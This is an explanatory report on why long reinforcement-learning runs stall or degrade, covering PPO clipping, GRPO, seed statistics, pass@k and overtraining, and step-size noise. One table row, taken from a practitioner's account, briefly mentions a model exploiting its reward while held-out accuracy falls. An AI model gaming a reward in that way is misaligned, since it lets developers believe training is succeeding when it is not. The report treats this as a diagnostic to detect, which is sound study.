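# Premature plateaus and performance degradation in long reinforcement-learning runs

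## What happens in a reinforcement-learning run, and what a plateau is

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and to improve language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

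Many runs stop improving well below the best achievable performance, and some get worse over time. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) extended a standard run in Kinetix, a simulated physics world with randomly generated tasks, and found that performance levelled off early and then declined. Such cases have become more common because fast simulators can now produce billions of steps of experience on modest hardware, but that experience is of little use to an agent that has stopped improving.

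### Policy, return, value and advantage

A toy example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the basic terms. The environment is a column of five cells. An agent in one of the three middle cells moves up or down one cell at a time, and the episode ends when it enters either end cell. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for every other move. Each step is called a transition and consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

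The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A small table would be enough for five cells, but in the runs this report covers, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always moves down from the central cell collects its reward of 1 on the second move, for a return of 0.9.

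The value of a state is the average return the policy earns from that state onward. If the agent tosses a coin at every step, the central cell has a value of about 0.38. Under the best policy, which always moves down, it has a value of 0.9. The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual behaviour. It is the average return from taking the action once and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. For the coin-tossing agent in the central cell, moving down has an advantage of +0.225 and moving up has an advantage of −0.225. Learning consists of making actions with positive advantage more likely.

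Nobody can compute these numbers exactly for a walking robot, so the algorithm estimates them from samples. Usually a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state.

Algorithms differ in which samples they can use. Some keep a replay buffer, a memory of old transitions that *Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features* (2022) describes as a way to get more out of each piece of experience. Q-learning can reuse old transitions because it estimates what each action is worth if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, which doesn't depend on who collected the data. As Murphy notes, the data can therefore come from older versions of the policy or even from another system's logs. On-policy algorithms instead learn from fresh rollouts, stretches of experience collected with the current policy, because their advantage estimates become outdated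 as the policy changes. For example, once the coin-tosser has learnt to move down 80% of the time, the advantage of moving down from the central cell has shrunk from 0.225 to about 0.07, and an update based on the old figure would overstate what is left to gain.

### One cycle of PPO

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is an on-policy algorithm designed to make several updates from each batch of data before the policy has changed too much for the batch to be useful. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a simpler alternative to earlier methods that solved a constrained optimisation problem at every update. Beukman and colleagues divide PPO into an outer loop, which collects data and replaces the policy, and an inner loop, which takes many gradient steps on that data.

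The cycle starts with data collection, in which the current policy runs for *K* steps in each of *N* parallel copies of the simulator. With 2,048 copies and 256 steps, this produces 524,288 transitions.

Next the algorithm computes an advantage for every transition. It starts from the critic's error on a single step,

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward and $V(s)$ the critic's prediction for state $s$. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step turned out better than predicted. Credit for a good action may arrive late, so the estimate adds the errors of the following steps with shrinking weights:

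$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, here 0.9, sets how far the estimate relies on the rewards that followed rather than on the critic's prediction.

In the inner loop, the algorithm splits the batch into 32 minibatches of 16,384 transitions and takes a gradient step on each. It goes through the whole batch eight times, for a total of 256 gradient steps, then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

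The trouble is that only the first of the 256 steps acts on the policy that produced the data. PPO's answer is the clipped objective, which the inner loop maximises:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for an average over the transitions in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that collected the data. It equals 1 at the start of the inner loop. $\bar\rho_t$ is the same ratio after clipping, which raises any value below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any value above 1 + ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a setting, often 0.2.

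Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 and the new policy already makes it 1.5 times as likely. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Because that is a constant, this transition contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1 with the same ratio, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, the minimum is −1.5, and the gradient still pushes the ratio back down. The minimum is there for this second case, because clipping alone would also remove the gradient that corrects the mistake.

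The last two terms of the objective are a penalty on the critic's squared error, which trains the critic, and a small bonus for entropy, which keeps the agent from settling on one action too soon. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines entropy as the average surprise of a random outcome. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), one that chooses them 80/20 has an entropy of 0.50, and one that always chooses the same action has an entropy of 0.

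Reusing a batch without such restraint can badly damage the policy. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The average without clipping was negative because on one task the trained agent ended up far worse than a random one.

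### Why clipping is only a loose limit

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over outcomes drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities and those of another. If the coin-tosser shifts to 60/40 in a cell, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one there is 0.02, and the ratio for the favoured action is exactly 1.2, the upper limit at ε = 0.2. A jump straight to 80/20 has a KL divergence of 0.22. (For the first update on a simulated hopping robot, Schulman and colleagues found the clipped objective at its maximum at a KL divergence of about 0.02 too.)

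PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimisation, capped this divergence, but PPO does not. Clipping removes a transition's gradient only after its ratio has left the permitted range, so a single large step can carry the ratio far outside. Gradients from other transitions can then push the clipped ratio further out, because all transitions share one network. Momentum, the part of earlier gradients that the optimiser carries over into later steps, can do the same. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, checked a million samples and found that the overall gradient pointed towards pushing the ratio further out in 25 to 45% of cases, depending on the task. On almost all their tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, where the nominal limit was 1.2.

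*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports similar figures for a simulated four-legged robot. With ε = 0.1, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and they grew without bound as the number of passes over each batch increased.

Even if clipping kept every ratio within its range, the policy could still move arbitrarily far, because the ratio covers only the action the agent took. In a state with three possible actions, an update can leave the sampled action's probability unchanged while moving all of the third action's probability to the second. The ratio is then 1, but the KL divergence between the old and new policies is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove the general version of this result for both discrete and continuous actions. ε therefore influences how far the policy moves per cycle but does not guarantee a limit, so the actual distance has to be measured.

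### The same cycle for a language model

The same scheme applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is one sampled answer. The reward typically comes once, at the end of the answer. With verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the generated code against its unit tests.

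The critic is the awkward part. It would be about as large as the language model itself, and it would have to predict at every token a reward that arrives only after the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore dropped it and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and grades each against the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

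Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer *i* and *G* is the number of answers in the group. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. The clipped objective then works as before, with a ratio for each token.

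If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

Language-model batches contain fewer rollouts than simulator batches, but each rollout is much longer and takes much more compute. For their mathematics runs, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use 48 prompts with 16 answers each, or 768 answers in all, and allow up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per answer. The inner loop is often short as well. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, and Khatri and colleagues compared one update with eight. With a single gradient step per batch, every ratio is still 1 when the step happens, so clipping has no effect.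 This is true only if the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them compute the same probabilities, and in practice the probabilities differ slightly.

### Plateau, degradation and collapse

A run has converged to the optimum when its performance stops rising because no policy does better. In the column of cells, an agent that always moves down has reached the optimum. A plateau is premature when performance stops improving lastingly at a level that a changed training setup could exceed. An agent stuck at 80/20 would be on a premature plateau, because the central cell would be worth 0.78 to it when it could be worth 0.9.

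A learning curve can look the same whether a run has reached the optimum or stalled below it. The toy problem has a known optimum, but most real tasks don't. Even in Kinetix, Beukman and colleagues could only approximate it, because some of the randomly generated tasks have no solution. The best evidence that a plateau is premature is therefore another run, with a different setup, that got further.

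Flatness is easier to establish, although it too depends on the choice of window. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) ended a phase of a four-legged robot's training once mean return differed by no more than 5% between two successive windows of 50,000 episodes. It also set conditions on minimum performance and spread. A run still improving by 4% per window could pass this test.

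Degradation is a sustained fall in evaluated performance as training continues, and a collapse is a sudden, severe fall. These definitions use evaluated performance because the training reward can rise while the model gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed language-model runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Compute, and two ways to waste it

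Researchers count compute in transitions, updates or GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). Transitions, summed over all parallel environments, measure how much experience the run has collected. Updates, or turns of the outer loop, measure how many times the policy has changed on new data. GPU-hours measure what the run costs, and they are the natural unit for language models, where the compute needed for a rollout varies with its length.

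The conversion between these units depends on the setup. Under the locomotion settings above, ten billion transitions come to about 19,000 updates, but doubling the number of environments would halve the number of updates for the same number of transitions. One setup can therefore outperform another at the same number of transitions but do worse at the same number of updates, so a plot needs a label showing which unit it uses.

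One way to waste extra compute is to train longer for no measurable gain. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes a GRPO run that came close to this. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy on 283 validation items rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 steps, but only to 25.4% after 150 more, a gain of about one correct item. These figures don't show whether the plateau was premature, because they include no altered setup that did better.

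In the second sense, compute is wasted when it improves performance much less than the same amount would under another setup. Khatri and colleagues give an example in which the setups differed in one technical detail. They fit a curve to each run to estimate its asymptote, the performance that the curve predicts for unlimited compute under a fixed setup. When they computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, in both the generating and the training software, the asymptote rose from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61. If the fit is right, more compute alone could not have closed that gap for the lower-precision run.

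A run can be wasteful because further training brings no improvement, or because another setup would bring more improvement with the same amount of training. Either can happen without the other. Further training doesn't improve the agent that always moves down, but neither would any other setup. A run that is still improving slowly but measurably may be wasting most of its training compared with a better setup. The run's own evaluations can reveal the first kind of waste if they are precise enough, but detecting the second requires a comparison run.

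## Confirming that a run has stopped improving

A run can still be improving when its curve looks flat. The curve may measure the wrong tasks, the test may be too small to show the gains, or the scale of the axis may hide a steady gain. Anyone who doesn't check for these problems can spend weeks trying to fix a run that was still improving.

### A fixed, held-out evaluation

The training score is a poor measure of progress when the training tasks change as the agent improves. In Kinetix, Beukman and colleagues drew part of the training levels from a curriculum called SFL, which selects levels that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. According to *No Regrets* (2024), the paper that introduced SFL, the agent solves about 50% of the selected levels. As the agent improves, SFL selects harder levels, so the success rate stays near 50%. Beukman and colleagues therefore measured progress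 on a fixed set of levels, sampled at random from the whole range of tasks.

A fixed test can still mislead if it is small. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the 95% interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ to either side. Near 50%, that is ±16 points with 36 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. One of Verma's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. A lucky early score like this can create a false plateau, because later checkpoints that are better fail to beat it. Testing two checkpoints on the same questions and comparing them question by question removes much of the error, since the questions are equally hard for both tests.

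The evaluation settings have to stay fixed too. One of Verma's models scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when it always chose the most probable next token, but 23.6 points lower when both could reason at length before answering. The choice of test also matters. Khatri and colleagues saw small-batch runs stagnate on downstream tests while the runs' validation scores were still rising.

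Confirming a plateau also requires waiting, because the training reward can lag behind the model's real ability. In Verma's runs the lag was roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps were almost no evidence of a plateau. The lag will differ in other setups.

### Several seeds, with intervals

Two runs with identical settings differ because each has its own random seed, which determines things like the network's initial weights and the order of the tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots that must respect safety limits, reports that on its eight easiest-level tasks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence.

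The number of seeds needed depends on how much runs vary. To detect a true difference Δ between two setups with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each setup needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Verma's runs had a σ of about 5 points, so confirming a 2-point gain would take about a hundred seeds per setup. Other language-model runs vary much less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters trained on programming tasks, and at most 0.5 for models with 32 billion. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent ended between 46.8% and 48.8%. With a σ of 1 point, the formula gives about four seeds for the same 2-point gain, although it is somewhat optimistic for such small numbers. It's worth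 measuring σ on the system in question before borrowing anyone's rule about seeds. (Khatri and colleagues allow a margin of ±0.02 on their fitted asymptotes.)

Testing for a plateau is a little easier than comparing two setups, because each run can serve as its own baseline. The test measures each seed's change between an early and a late checkpoint, with an interval across seeds. The interval supports a plateau only if it contains zero and excludes any gain large enough to matter. Containing zero is not enough by itself, because two noisy runs will nearly always produce an interval that does.

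The mean across seeds can stay flat even though no single run is on a plateau, for example if two seeds improve while a third collapses. The plot should therefore include the individual curves.

### A logarithmic compute axis

Many runs gain roughly the same amount each time their compute doubles, at least for a while. If *C* is compute and *b* the gain per doubling, the performance is

$$P(C) = a + b\log_2 C, \qquad \frac{dP}{dC} = \frac{b}{C\ln 2}.$$

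When a run gains a fixed number of points per doubling of compute, its slope on a linear axis is inversely proportional to the compute already used. For example, a run that gains 3 points per doubling from step 1 to step 1,024 gains 30 points in total, with 18 in the first 64 steps and 3 in the last 512. The second half of this run looks almost level on a linear axis, although the whole run is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

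The fair test is therefore to compare the gain over the latest doubling of training steps with the gain over the one before. A short extension can't show whether the run has stopped improving, because going from 1,000 steps to 1,100 would add only 0.4 points even if the gain per doubling had stayed the same.

In the Kinetix experiments, the default run levelled off before ten billion transitions, while the run with over a million parallel environments was still improving at a trillion. On a linear axis up to a trillion, the first ten billion transitions take up 1% of the width. A logarithmic axis gives equal width to each of the 6.6 doublings between ten billion and a trillion.

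A logarithmic training axis compresses the most recent part of a run. The last tenth covers only 0.15 of a doubling, so a decline that has just begun is easy to miss. A linear plot of the recent checkpoints shows such a decline more clearly.

### A flat start before the first success

Some runs are flat from the beginning and then improve abruptly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, documented such a case with DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. They chose a family of puzzles in an invented programming language, on which a 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@128 of zero. (Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in *k* sampled attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy.)

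The model made no progress when it was rewarded only for fully correct programs, because every answer failed. The researchers then rewarded it for each test case its program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with hardly any program passing every test. From that checkpoint, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved less than 1% of the problems for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

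This flat stretch was not a plateau, because almost no improvement had come before it. But an observer at step 400 could not have known from the score alone whether to wait. With the same warm-up, the rate of full solutions on a harder family of puzzles stayed at zero throughout.

The count of successes is more informative than the percentage. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 answers per step, 16 for each of 48 problems. A success rate of 0.5% would look like zero on most plots, but with that many samples it means about four correct answers per step. Under the GRPO formula, a single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of +3.9, so a few successes can have a strong effect. If 100 steps produce no successes, the true rate is probably below 0.004% (three divided by the 76,800 attempts), and waiting longer is much less likely to help.

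### An estimate of the achievable maximum

A score of 60% means something different if the best possible score is 65% than if it is 100%. When tasks are randomly generated, the share that can be solved varies widely. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), about 85% of problems were solvable when the generator fitted the task to the level. When it picked the two independently, even a perfect agent could have solved only 3 to 4%, because the rest were unsolvable.

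Impossible tasks are hard to identify, and *Kinetix* (2024) calls unsolvable levels "largely intractable to determine". Treating every unsolved task as impossible would make the estimated maximum too low. In *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark of survival tasks in virtual worlds, the first people to play the 1,000 generated levels failed to solve 26 of them, but additional players solved 20 of those.

The share of tasks that at least one agent or person has solved is a lower bound on what is possible, and it rises as more of them try. For a language model, pass@k with a large *k* is an easy way to get such a bound, provided that a lucky guess can't pass the check. The checker can also lower the highest score a run can reach. Verma warns that a program that compares answers as strings will mark 1/2 as wrong when the stored answer is 0.5.

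### Training and validation scores side by side

A run can keep improving on its training tasks after it has stopped improving on anything else. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 competition problems. The model sampled eight answers to each problem.

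For the first five epochs, the success rate on training problems and accuracy on 500 validation problems rose together. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation accuracy stayed near 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems on which at least seven of the model's eight answers were correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so by the end the model was training mostly on problems it had nearly mastered.

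Chen and colleagues measured pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) and pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) on two harder sets of problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The arithmetic of pass@k shows how both can happen. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

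$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose training raises *p* from 0.80 to 0.90 on one problem and lowers it from 0.01 to 0.001 on another. Their average pass@1 rises by about 4.5 points. Pass@256 stays at practically 100% on the first problem but falls from 92% to 23% on the second.

Chen and colleagues argue that most updates in such a run are of the first sort. One correct answer in eight suggests that *p* is around 1/8, which already makes pass@256 indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the answers the model already favours. To test this, they trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, with a reward that still penalised those failures. Pass@256 then rose above the original model's level on the harder tests.

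The model still learned to solve some new problems as it lost others. On three held-out tests, the original model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts, and by epoch 20 the trained model could solve 38 of them. But it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the original model could solve. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may easily fail every attempt the next time. However, the original model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times each, and those losses are hard to explain by chance.

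The fall in pass@256 is better supported than the plateau in pass@1. The paper reports only one training run per method, and the learning rate shrank on a fixed schedule, which may itself have flattened pass@1 in the later epochs. A variant that gave less weight to correct answers kept improving in pass@1, which was 74.0%, 75.6% and 76.5% on the validation problems at epochs 5, 10 and 20. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder tests, its pass@1 was 36.3%, 37.3% and 38.5%, a gain of about one point each time the number of epochs doubled, with no sign of slowing. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 77.4% to 73.7% over the same epochs. Whether that run should have stopped at epoch 5 depends on whether its users will sample one answer or hundreds.

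### Stalled or saturated

Once the held-out score is flat, Verma distinguishes a stalled run, which has lost its learning signal although the model could still improve, from a saturated run, which has already achieved the available gain. The two can look the same on a reward plot, so Verma also checks how many groups are unanimous, meaning that all answers to a prompt got the same reward, which gives every answer zero advantage.

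| Training reward | Unanimous groups | Held-out score | Verma's reading and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat below the ceiling | Most | Flat | Stalled: change the data, the reward or the grouping |
| Flat near a sensible ceiling | Groups still vary | Flat | Saturated: stop |
| Flat | Most | Rising | Learning from the remaining mixed groups: continue |
| Flat | Few or a moderate share | Not yet moved | Possible lag: wait |
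| Rising | Any share | Falling | The model is exploiting the reward: stop and audit it |

The third row comes from a run that Verma nearly ended by mistake. A 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics had zero reward and zero loss on about 70% of its steps, and Verma had drafted the order to end the run. But the model was learning on the other steps, where the mean reward was 0.48.

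The second row is less reliable than it looks, because a saturated run will often have mostly unanimous groups too and would count as stalled by that number alone. For example, if a model solves every problem with probability 0.95, all eight answers will be correct in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of groups. It helps to log the all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, since many all-wrong groups mean that the tasks are too hard for the model, while many all-correct groups mean that they are now too easy.

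### Whether to leave a saturated run alone

Verma's example of saturation is a run that settled at 94 to 95% on grade-school mathematics problems. Verma advises accepting such a plateau, because there is usually nothing more to gain and further changes just add noise. Two experiments have tested whether a model can still learn from problems it nearly always solves.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) selected 2,147 problems that a small reasoning model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems raised the model's average on five mathematics tests only from 40.6% to 40.7%. They then took one of the rare wrong answers to each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there.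 This raised the average to 44.5%, slightly above the 44.0% reached with an equal number of new, harder problems. When this training also levelled off, collecting new mistakes from the improved model brought further gains.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained models only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were right. They asked the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two in each group of eight. Across eight tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.53 with this change and 28.93 with ordinary GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.22 and 38.74. Restoring a non-zero advantage was not enough by itself. When they only added two imaginary zero rewards to each group's calculation, the larger model fell to 32.90, below the 35.76 it had scored before training.

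More sampling can help as well: in *BroRL* (2025), a model that had stopped improving with 16 answers per prompt improved again with 512.

Verma's advice therefore holds for an unchanged setup, where Kim and colleagues gained only 0.1 points. But a plateau in that setup doesn't show that the model can't improve further, even by training on the same problems. Both experiments measured progress on other tests, though, and neither shows that a score of 95% on the original benchmark could have risen.

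### A worked reading of three metrics that disagree

The following numbers are invented. A language model trains for 800 steps with eight answers per prompt, and the table gives averages over five seeds. The held-out test has 500 problems.

| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training success | 52% | 60% | 68% | 76% |
| Held-out pass@1 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
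| Held-out pass@64 | 84% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Groups all correct | 14% | 22% | 35% | 51% |
| Groups all wrong | 20% | 16% | 13% | 11% |

Training success rises by 8 points with every doubling, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no plateau. Held-out pass@1 gains 4.0 points, then 2.0, then 0.4. Pass@64 peaks at step 200 and then falls.

Between steps 400 and 800, pass@1 changed by +0.9, −0.3, +0.6, +0.2 and +0.6 points across the five seeds. The mean change is +0.4, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +1.0, so the gain may not be real. The first three seeds alone have the same mean, but their interval runs from −1.2 to +2.0, which would not have ruled out a gain nearly as large as the previous one. With all five, we can conclude that the last 400 steps improved pass@1 by at most about a point.

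The most likely explanation is overtraining, meaning that the model is getting more reliable on its training problems but this no longer carries over to new ones. The run isn't stalled, because 38% of its groups are still mixed and training success is rising. It isn't at a ceiling either, because at step 200 the model could solve 85% of the held-out problems within 64 attempts, so a pass@1 of 56.4% is far below what is possible.

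The step-400 checkpoint is practically as good as the last one for users who will sample one answer, and it took half the compute to train. Step 200 is the best of the four checkpoints for users who will sample 64 answers and can check them. Either way, it makes sense to stop the run and use the remaining compute to try a changed setup from one of these checkpoints.

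## Testing whether the policy changes too much for the data it has

One common cause of a premature plateau is that each outer-loop iteration changes the policy more than its data can justify. A checkpoint from the stalled run is enough to test for this. Beukman and colleagues argue that it explains some plateaus in tasks where rewards are plentiful and the network can still learn. In the runs they studied, the policy kept changing a lot with every update even though performance had stopped improving.

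### The outer loop as noisy gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent improves a set of parameters by repeatedly stepping in a direction estimated from a random sample of data. Because the direction is an estimate, every step has a useful part and a random part. Near the optimum, the slope becomes shallow and the useful part shrinks, but the random part doesn't. Eventually the random part undoes as much progress as the useful part makes, and the parameters keep moving around the optimum without settling.

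Beukman and colleagues apply this picture to PPO by treating the whole inner loop as one step. The outer step size is how far the policy moves between one round of data collection and the next. The update noise is the error from estimating the true objective with a finite batch of rollouts.

Suppose a walking robot happened to do well after several clumsy movements in one batch. The inner loop makes those movements more likely. If the policy changes only slightly, this does little harm and the next batch will probably correct it, but a large change makes the robot perform worse, and the next update then has to correct that damage while introducing new errors. More passes over the same batch don't help, because they fit the sample more closely without adding information about the true objective.

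On this account, smaller outer steps or more data per update should raise the plateau. Steps that are too small should make learning slow.

### A problem with a known optimum

To show the effect in isolation, Beukman and colleagues also ran ordinary gradient descent on a much simpler problem, minimising the sum of the squares of 50 numbers, where the optimum is zero for all of them. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√50 to each coordinate of the gradient and tried step sizes of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.003. The run with the largest step size levelled off far from the optimum, while the run with the smallest was still approaching it after 300 steps.

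A short calculation explains both outcomes. It is an illustration and not a result from their paper, which shows only simulated curves. The true gradient of x·x is 2x. With step η and noise ξ, one update is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,(2x_k + \xi_k) = (1-2\eta)\,x_k - \eta\,\xi_k.$$

The noise has a mean squared length of 50 × 9/50 = 9. It averages zero and doesn't depend on x, so the mean squared distance from the optimum, D, follows

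$$D_{k+1} = (1-2\eta)^2 D_k + 9\eta^2.$$

In the long run D stops changing. Setting both sides to the same value gives

$$D = \frac{9\eta^2}{1-(1-2\eta)^2} = \frac{9\eta}{4(1-\eta)}.$$

For η = 0.1 this is 0.25, so the typical distance (the square root) is 0.5. The typical distance is about 0.15 for η = 0.01 and 4.5 for η = 0.9.

Without noise, steps of 0.9 and 0.1 would both shrink the distance to the optimum by 20% per update, so both runs would reach it equally fast, although the larger step would overshoot it each time. With noise, the run with the larger step ends up nine times as far from the optimum.

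The table gives the typical distance for runs that start 10 units from the optimum.

| Step η | After 30 updates | After 300 updates | After 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.003 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 0.08 |

The best step size falls as runs get longer, from 0.1 for 30 updates to 0.01 for 300 and 0.003 for 3,000. A step size tuned on short runs will therefore cause a plateau in a long run.

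Using more data per update also lowers the floor. Averaging over four times as much data cuts the noise's mean squared length from 9 to 9/4. D falls to a quarter, so the distance halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 at η = 0.1. Cutting the step to 0.025 with the original amount of data reduces the distance to about the same value, 0.24, but takes about four times as many updates. Each of those updates uses a quarter as much data, so both methods need about the same total. The larger batch saves time if many simulators can collect the data at once.

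### PPO-EWMA and the age of the reference policy

Testing this account on PPO requires a way to change the outer step without changing the data. Beukman and colleagues used PPO-EWMA, a variant from Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. In the clipped objective, the old policy has two functions. It corrects for the fact that the data came from a different policy, and it is the reference point from which clipping measures how far the new policy has moved. Only the correction needs the policy that actually collected the data. Hilton and colleagues therefore use a separate reference policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, for clipping:

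$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\,\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The bar again marks the clipped ratio. The reference policy's weights are an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of the current weights, and the algorithm updates them after every gradient step:

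$$\theta_{\text{prox}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{prox}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta.$$

The average age of the weights in this average, counted in gradient steps, is its centre of mass:

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{1}{1-\beta} - 1.$$

With β = 1024/1025, the centre of mass is 1,024. A high centre of mass makes the reference old and the regularisation strong, because clipping keeps the policy near a much earlier version of itself. If the centre of mass is low, the reference stays close to the current policy, so the policy can change a lot in one inner loop while its ratio to the reference stays near 1.

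The equivalent setting in ordinary PPO is the average age of its reference. With 256 gradient steps per batch, that age runs from 0 to 255 steps and averages about 128. Beukman and colleagues compared centres of mass of 8, 256 and 4,096, so the smallest regularises much more weakly than their default PPO and the largest much more strongly. They also found that a suitable clipping limit ε could mostly offset a change in the centre of mass. This suggests that the two settings control the same thing and that the findings carry over to ordinary PPO.

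Hilton and colleagues had checked separately that the reference policy need not be the one that collected the data. On 16 procedurally generated video games, they stored each batch before training on it. Even a short delay hurt ordinary PPO's performance. With a separate reference policy, performance hardly fell until the data was about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 steps. The additional pass through the reference network raised PPO's computation by 30%, not counting the simulator.

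### Signs in the logs

With a centre of mass of 8, performance levelled off early, while the KL divergence from the data-collecting policy and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) both stayed large. The simple problem behaves the same way. After settling, the run with a step of 0.9 moves about 8.5 units per update but stays about 4.5 units from the optimum. The run with a step of 0.1 moves only 0.3 units per update.

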